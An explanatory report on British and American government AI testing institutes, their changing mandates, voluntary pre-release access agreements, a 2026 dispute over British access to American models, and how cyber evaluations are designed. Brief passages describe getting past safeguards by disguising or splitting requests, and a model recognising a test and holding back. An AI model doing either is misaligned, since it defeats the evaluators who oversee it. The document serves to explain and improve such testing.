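# Government AI testing institutes and pre-deployment access agreements

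## What government AI testing institutes are and how their mandates have changed

A government AI testing institute is a public body that examines advanced AI models and reports what they can do, how well their safeguards work and what risks they pose to the public. Governments began creating these institutes in 2023. The two main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Both focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and decide whether and when to release them. Much of the institutes' testing takes place before release, and most of it depends on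 the developer's consent.

Both institutes have been renamed. AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 its NIST home page used the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though a model assessment on that page still used the older abbreviation. The name changes reflect a disagreement about which dangers a government should test for.

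### Regulators, developers and private evaluators

The British government has never given AISI the power to block an AI model's release, whereas a medicines agency can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer supplies the evidence it wants. AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was published by its first parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It states that the institute "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Nor would AISI certify any system as safe, partly because testers may fail to find the limit of what a model can do, so a clean result can mean that they missed the danger. Under DSIT's definition, an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test". CAISI is not a regulator either and works through voluntary agreements.

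Developers test their own models, and their teams know those models best, but they also work for companies that want to sell them. In 2023, DSIT complained that developers' tests followed no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. If a developer announces that its new model gives no useful help with nerve agents, readers have to trust the developer's questions, grading and threshold.

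A private evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, is separate from the developer, which removes part of that difficulty. DSIT found only a few private organisations that tested the most advanced systems, and it wanted AISI to support them rather than compete with them. It claimed that a state body has the advantages of public accountability and access to the "very sensitive knowledge" needed for tests related to national security. The claim about access is more convincing for nuclear or biological weapons than for cyber attacks, since security companies employ many people who know how to break into a network.

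### The basic concepts

A *pre-deployment test* is an evaluation of a model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. Suppose testers receive a model two weeks before launch and find that it writes working attack code for a common type of server. The developer can still retrain the model, add a filter or delay the launch. If the testers find this a month after launch, other people may already have noticed it and could use it before anyone fixes the problem.

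Testers measure two things that are easily confused. *Capability testing* measures what a model can do. *Safeguard testing* measures how hard it is to make the model do it despite the developer's trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. If a model refuses to help grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, testers learn something about its safeguards but nothing about its knowledge of microbiology. To measure that knowledge, they need a *reduced-safeguard model*, a version whose protections the developer has weakened or removed, so that it answers and a specialist can grade the answer. To measure the safeguards, they leave all the protections in place and try to get the answer anyway, for instance by disguising the request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A model that knows a great deal and has fairly good safeguards is a greater concern than one that knows very little and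 has weak safeguards.

*Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance in a test. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it has one attempt and no tools may pass when testers give it a command line, somewhere to keep notes and fifty attempts. An attacker with time and money would supply all of these, so a tester who does not will underestimate what the attacker could do with the model. In 2023, DSIT called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it an early research topic for AISI.

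All this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* does not, because it has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in this form on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists a completed CAISI assessment of it. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

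### The founding of the two institutes

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British prime minister and technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce had three jobs: research and evaluation on the safety of advanced AI, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The new institute took over only the first, and DSIT kept the other two as policy functions. This separated the testers from the officials who promote the technology, at least formally.

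The change came on 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that day that the Taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure" (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government presented the institute as Britain's contribution to the safety-testing collaboration that national leaders and frontier developers had agreed at the summit. DSIT gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

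What the institute was to test for matters most for later comparison. DSIT set out four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities useful to criminals and hostile states, in cyber crime, chemistry and biology, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and the acquisition of weapons.
- Societal impacts: psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.
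- System safety and security, which covers the strength of safeguards and the protection of model weights against theft.
- Loss of control, the possibility that human overseers can no longer constrain a system, with tests for deceiving operators, self-replication and adapting to attempts to intervene.

The American institute dates from the same week. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023, and the Department of Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST two days later. The department's plans for it included standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. NIST also formed a consortium of outside organisations for the institute. The National reported in *US government AI oversight body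 removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) that the consortium had about 200 industry partners when it began work in 2024.

### Britain replaces safety with security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth and a more efficient state, but argued that neither would come unless the country could mitigate the risks of AI. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would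 set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Most of the attention went to the statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 programme had included bias, under societal impacts, but freedom of speech was not among its four areas, so the government was ruling out work on free speech that it had never assigned. The phrase makes more sense as a signal, to Washington or to critics at home, that the institute would not judge what chatbots may say.

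The February announcement added fraud and child sexual abuse, along with a team to study them. The 2023 plan had mentioned cyber crime in general terms but named neither of these. The announcement did not mention loss of control, although a quarter of the original testing programme concerned systems that escape human control without a criminal directing them. AISI continued to work on the problem, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as their designers intend.

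### The United States replaces safety with standards and innovation

The 2024 Republican platform, as quoted by The National, called Order 14110 "dangerous" and promised to repeal it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that would stifle innovation. Three days after the revocation, a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, told officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Order 14110. The US institute lost the presidential programme that had given rise to it, but kept operating under its old name for more than four months before it was renamed.

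Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, settled its future in June 2025. His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, combined a combative quotation with a fairly technical list of tasks. The quotation complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The list gave CAISI six tasks:

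- To develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
- To make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
- To assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- To look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control.
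- To coordinate evaluation with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- To represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

CAISI's evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favors risks that testers can show today. They can show that a model finds software flaws, but they cannot show in the same way that a future model would resist correction. They could still try, because "such as" means the list is not exhaustive. The fourth task mentions "covert, malicious behavior", which worries researchers who study loss of control, but the department wrote that task for adversaries' systems, not American ones.

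In July 2025 the White House added to these tasks in America's AI Action Plan, a set of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was also to maintain national security tests and to examine adversaries' AI systems used in critical infrastructure and the wider economy for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. The plan also recommended that CAISI study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

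NIST's outside consortium changed along with the institute. The Action Plan called for the consortium to work with industry on measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and in May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the group's name. Its research topics changed less than its name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and another on bias, misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. The bias research now serves different users, though. That group works with the intelligence agencies' research arm, and NIST says its purpose is to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis.

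### The "super intelligence" order

The American institute's third name resulted from Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms. Hindustan Times, which published the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, described the order as an attempt to improve the technology's poor reputation and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

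The order has little legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, binds no private party and carries no penalty, and that "super intelligence" for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations or contracts. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a statutory definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a wider or narrower definition than the current one, every law that relies on the current definition could change in scope.

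NIST complied quickly. Its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new wording by 30 September. By 24 November the centre had its third name. Its six tasks were the same as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaced "AI" throughout and "NIST staff" replaced a named NIST laboratory. On that day the centre also asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "uplift" means the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help. The new term can mislead readers. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, researchers reserve it for a system better than people at every conceivable task, but an "SI evaluation" from NIST may concern an ordinary chatbot.

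### A narrower focus, or a loss?

The table compares AISI's founding list of risks with the lists that accompanied the two renamings in 2025. The American list from November 2026 matches the one from June 2025. The 2023 Commerce announcement has no column because it was too general, but it mentioned standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which none of CAISI's six tasks covers.

| Risk | AISI, November 2023 | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
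|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cyber crime in general | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out | No |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Yes | No | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No |
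| Backdoors in foreign models | No | No | Yes |

Ministers and the institute's leadership said the new name matched the work it was already doing. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then AISI, said in the government's announcement that the focus "from the start has been on security". The first two rows of the table support this view. Those are also the risks on which a state can contribute most, because some of the relevant expertise is in its own laboratories and intelligence services. CAISI's later work is consistent with the same view. In May 2026 it agreed with three more developers to test their models before release, as ABC Color reported in *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). A month later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced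 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, put models with advanced cyber capabilities under a separate review. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, however, saw the order as an admission that the administration was forced "to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

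Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" is harder to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, which removed bias from the institute's focus. Either AISI had never done much of the work on societal impacts promised in its founding document, or its work did change. The trade press took the second view. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that AISI would stop focusing on bias and free speech and focus on cyber security and crime instead. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explained that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

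DSIT's 2023 definitions support TechRadar's distinction but also complicate it. They define AI safety as covering physical, psychological, social and economic harms, whether "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. In the institute's new name, "security" has a third meaning, protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI, which does not easily cover accidents. No attacker is involved when a biased system turns down loan applicants or when a system escapes its operators' control. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued to work on loss of control, and it again describes its mission broadly, as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has not returned to bias in the same way. How much the public loses as a result depends on who else does that work. DSIT had always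 meant to rely on others for it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but while those bodies can study released products, they have no comparable claim to see a model before its release.

The institutes were never offered independence from ministers, so the charge that they have lost independence needs some care. In 2023, DSIT promised evaluation "independent of commercial pressures". A minister renamed AISI in a speech, a cabinet secretary renamed CAISI in a statement, and an order about vocabulary changed the name again. This kind of political control affects the choice of what to test, before any results exist.

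Britain has since moved AI testing closer to AI promotion. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the one of 2023, to direct the government's AI strategy and pursue growth. In September AISI's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became that taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A tester who works near the prime minister can get a warning heard, but Leung is now also closer to people whose job is to promote the technology, an arrangement that splitting the original Taskforce had avoided. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a more practical public warning from Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments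 reorganise them at random.

CAISI tests American companies' models, serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, and defends the same companies against foreign regulation. An official can do all three honestly, but the duties can conflict. A finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators an argument for rules that CAISI has instructions to oppose, and CAISI's mandate doesn't specify which duty should come first in that case.

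## Getting access: what the voluntary agreements give and leave out

CAISI and AISI can test an open-weight model without permission. But the developers of the leading American models keep the weights private and sell access instead. To test one of these models before release, an institute needs an *access agreement*, a usually voluntary arrangement in which a developer lets a government body test its models. Both governments have announced several of these agreements, but the announcements cover only some of the terms that determine how good the tests can be.

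### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do. The institute was to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so neither company had a legal duty to hand over a model.

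The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI also said it had revised its earlier partnerships to reflect Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Those partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

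NIST did not list the changes, but its two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 it wrote about safety risks, ways to mitigate them and cooperation with Britain. In 2026 it wrote about national security, classified testing and "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention Britain. But press releases are weak evidence of what the agreements contain, and AISI and CAISI were still working together after CAISI got its new mandate. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they had worked with the two institutes to strengthen their safeguards.

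By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, which shows that developers did share models under the voluntary system. NIST didn't break the figure down by developer. It also gave the number just after describing tests both before and after release, so it's unclear what share took place before release.

### The British arrangements

The UK government published memoranda with three developers in 2025. The memoranda set out broad partnerships on AI in public services, science and the economy, and a small part of each covers AISI's work.

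- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues an existing research collaboration between Anthropic and AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI.
- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. OpenAI's work with AISI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.
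- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes furthest, because under it Google DeepMind provides AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models".

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They are probably not the documents that govern AISI's tests. The first two refer to existing partnerships with AISI, and Google DeepMind had been testing its most capable models with AISI since November 2023, two years before its memorandum (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). All three also leave any binding agreements unaffected, so AISI may have contracts with these companies, on confidentiality for example, that the public has not seen.

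Microsoft announced its agreements with AISI and CAISI together. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it promised "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" but did not specify whether AISI would see the models before release. The AISI agreement seems more like a research programme. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, it covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and a study of how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts.

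Combining testing with commercial cooperation puts ministers in an awkward position. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, the company will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of Gemini, its main model, based on England's national curriculum. The technology secretary who signed for these services was also responsible for the institute that might find fault with the company's models. DSIT included a clause under which participation would neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in competitions for government contracts. This sensibly protects the company's rivals, but it does little to protect a tester whose findings embarrass one of the government's partners.

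### The terms, one by one

The table shows what the announcements and memoranda disclose about nine terms. "Not stated" means the term is missing from these documents, although a private contract may cover it.

| Term | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version and timing | Before and after release; no number of days | "Priority" access to Google DeepMind's models; no number of days |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers "frequently" provide them | Not stated |
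| Query access or weights | Not stated | Not stated |
| Visible reasoning | Not stated | Joint research with Google DeepMind; access during tests not stated |
| Help from engineers | Joint work on test methods with Microsoft | Technical exchange with Google DeepMind, and possibly with OpenAI |
| Confidentiality | Other US agencies may take part; the rest not stated | Rules for personal data only |
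| Developer's review before publication | Not stated | Joint publications with Google DeepMind; review rights not stated |
| Duration and exit | Not stated | 36 months for Google DeepMind; no exit terms |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so an agreement needs to specify which version testers will get as well as when. Suppose testers examine a version on 1 June, the developer then trains it further on programming, and customers receive the result on 25 June. The cyber test results are then out of date and probably underestimate what the released model can do. Testing only the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time to fix anything. Ideally, testers would get an early version and then the final one, with a list of the changes. NIST's promise of access before release would cover this arrangement,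 but a developer could also meet it by providing the model the evening before launch.

Institutes with early access can also be given versions of a model that the public never gets. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the versions of two models AISI had tested for cyber capabilities were not available to the general public. This is reasonable, because a capability test may need a special version, but readers of the results need to know how the tested version differed from the public one.

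Without a reduced-safeguard model, testers can't tell whether a vague answer about a toxin shows ignorance or a partial refusal. NIST's word "frequently" implies that CAISI sometimes works without such a model, but NIST did not name the developers or explain the exceptions. For safeguard testing, the developer must separately agree not to close testers' accounts when its monitoring catches them misusing the model. Otherwise, the test will end the first time they are caught.

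*Query access* means that testers send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive its answers. This is enough for sets of questions and for many exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network. Testers who had the model's weights could also train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge, examine the internal calculations behind an answer, and keep their questions from the developer's staff. But every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, and nobody can recall a stolen model. Query access with a few extra permissions may therefore be the better choice for most tests.

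Officials cannot send secret test questions containing classified weapons data to a company's ordinary servers, so either the model has to run on a secure government system or the developer has to provide a secure system of its own. NIST said the agreements "support testing in classified environments" but did not explain which method CAISI uses.

Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can hide this text from users or show them only a summary. A tester who sees only the final answer cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, gave up early, or recognised the exercise as a test and held back. Isaac and Larter report that Google DeepMind and AISI are researching how to monitor this reasoning, which suggests that AISI sees some of it, but they don't promise that AISI will see it in every pre-deployment test. The text is also not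 a complete record of how a model reached its answer, so testers should check it against the model's behaviour.

Help from the developer's engineers affects elicitation most. A new model may perform well only with a particular prompt format or set of tools, which its engineers know and outsiders may spend days working out. Until they do, their results will understate what the model can do. Under its agreement with CAISI, Microsoft is to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for testing, which goes well beyond answering technical questions. But a company that helps build a test learns what is in it and could train later models on similar tasks. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests private.

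Confidentiality lets developers keep launch dates and technical methods from competitors, and lets testers keep their questions out of training data. But it matters who else may see the results. If a CAISI tester finds that a model can break into hospital systems, the finding is of little use unless the tester can pass it to the agencies that defend hospitals. CAISI can do this at least in part, because evaluators from across the US government may take part in its tests and give feedback through TRAINS, a group of experts from several agencies. The published British memoranda are less informative on this point. The one with Google DeepMind has rules on personal data, but personal data is rarely the sensitive part of a test for weapons knowledge.

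A developer has good reasons to read a report before publication, such as correcting errors or removing instructions that would help an attacker. But a right to remove trade secrets is very different from a right to remove criticism, and a review without a deadline can delay a report until the next model has made it irrelevant. Isaac and Larter promise joint reports with AISI. These may be good research, but they are no substitute for reports that AISI writes alone, because a co-author has a say in every sentence.

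The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The other two agreements have no end date. None of the three has a notice period or is binding, so a developer could stop cooperating in the middle of a test. Government reorganisations add to the uncertainty. DSIT ceased to exist about seven months after it published the Google DeepMind memorandum, but the technology secretary had signed on behalf of the Crown, so the arrangement presumably continued.

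No agreement lets either institute stop a release, and NIST describes the changes that result from its tests as "voluntary product improvements". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't even require a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. One argument for leaving things this way is that developers currently lend their engineers and hand over models without safeguards, and they might be less generous to a body that could use the results to block a product. But access then lasts only as long as the developer and its own government want it to.

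### How Britain lost access in September 2026

In April, AISI evaluated a Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from this work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. AISI still published findings on Mythos 5 in August, but the US government had shown that it could cut off foreigners' access to an American model regardless of what the developer wanted.

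Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given AISI the model to test, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office was calmer in public, and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

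Anthropic explained little. It said in its launch post that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic suggested that the government had some part in the decision, but did not claim that the government had ordered anything.

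Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", so the company had not singled out AISI. He also argued that AISI's relationships allowed it to test a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

That defence is partly convincing. If two companies' models are about equally capable, the government can test one to learn roughly what the other can do, and Astra was a good model to have tested. But each developer builds its own safeguards, so AISI could not learn from Astra how easily someone might misuse Mythos 5.1.

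On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, published that day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* summarised reports that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment.

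A senior US official presented the request as routine, saying that the developers were American and that the White House had treated every earlier frontier model the same way, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration wanted to review the models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious reason when a model is good at finding software flaws, because each additional user could leak the flaws before anyone has fixed them. But the official's claim about past policy is hard to assess. AISI had tested Astra before its public release a few weeks earlier, which fits the claim only if American testers had already finished with it.

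According to this account, the White House had asked for a delay, and Britain would get access later. But if the American review lasts until launch day, a delay prevents Britain from testing the model before deployment, just as a refusal would.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request had also led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, since Anthropic referred to the US government. But the other reports are more cautious, and none of them gives the date of the request, so Anthropic may have decided to withhold the model before the White House asked.

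On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had restored British access after lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI waited longer in at least one case, as 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1.

In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said that the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported. The word "retain" was a careful choice because it implies that the government had not lost access, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express. Narayan also announced that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and reports of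 the White House request had not mentioned Google. His speech therefore doesn't show that AISI had received the models at the centre of the dispute.

Stronger wording in Britain's memorandum with Anthropic would probably not have prevented any of this. A company will usually put a request from its own government ahead of a promise to a foreign testing institute, and export restrictions would leave it no choice. Protection would have to come from an agreement between the two governments. There was one in April 2024, when the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and "share model access", as AISI announced. A later agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, has a section on the institutes that covers measurement standards, understanding of advanced capabilities and staff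 exchanges, but not shared access to models. Narayan did not promise that the October settlement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### A checklist for judging an access agreement

- Which version do the testers receive, how many days before release, and does the developer have to tell them about later changes?
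- Do they get a reduced-safeguard model as well as the version that customers will use?
- Can they read the model's full reasoning, and can they retrain the model or inspect its internal workings when queries are not enough?
- May they pass urgent findings to other agencies, allied governments and legislators?
- What can the developer remove from a report, and by what deadline?
- How much notice must a party give before it leaves, and can the testers finish work in progress?
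- If the testers find a serious danger, does the developer have to reply before it releases the model?
- If the developer is foreign, has its government agreed to the access too?

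## Testing a model before release, step by step

A pre-deployment test starts when a developer gives testers access to a model and ends when the testers write up their findings. The choices they make in between can lead them to miss a dangerous ability (a *false negative*) or to credit the model with an ability it doesn't have (a *false positive*), perhaps because the model found a shortcut through the exercise. AISI's cyber tests illustrate most of these choices, especially its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations.

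### Choosing models, risks and comparisons

An institute can't test every model, so it has to choose which ones to test. In October 2024 AISI wrote that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general capability. This keeps testers from spending weeks on a model that can do nothing new, but it could also lead them to overlook a specialised model, such as one trained only on biology, that is dangerous in a single field.

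The testers then choose which risk areas to examine, because they will not find dangers they do not look for. In late 2024 AISI published two joint tests with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and one of OpenAI's o1 (18 December). Both covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards.

Testers also need something to compare a score with. If a model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about laboratory work, they can't tell whether that is alarming without knowing how last year's model or a trained biologist would do. The institutes compared Claude with its own predecessor and with OpenAI's models, and on some biology tasks with human experts. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that Claude, using specialist software, matched and sometimes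 beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The Center, an advocacy group, considered this a serious danger in a model with weak safeguards. But working with sequences on a computer is only part of making a pathogen, and the comparison did not measure the laboratory work.

The baselines for o1 included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the two models performed about equally in technical areas such as biological research, and that o1 had problems with reliability and using tools. A low score from such a model is hard to interpret because better tools might have raised it. The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

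### Picking tasks that are hard enough

AISI has made its cyber tests harder as models have improved. In 2023 it started by questioning chatbots, then moved to *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. By spring 2026 it had 95 of these narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers help AISI avoid tests that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

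These exercises test one skill at a time, but an attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticizes the exercises as unrealistic and says they barely represent the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model tries to carry out a whole attack.

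The best known of them is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Testers also count the steps completed, which shows how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that got stuck at the first step.

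A range can also measure the wrong skill. AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the equipment, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same way. To measure industrial skill separately, testers would have to start a model beyond the office network.

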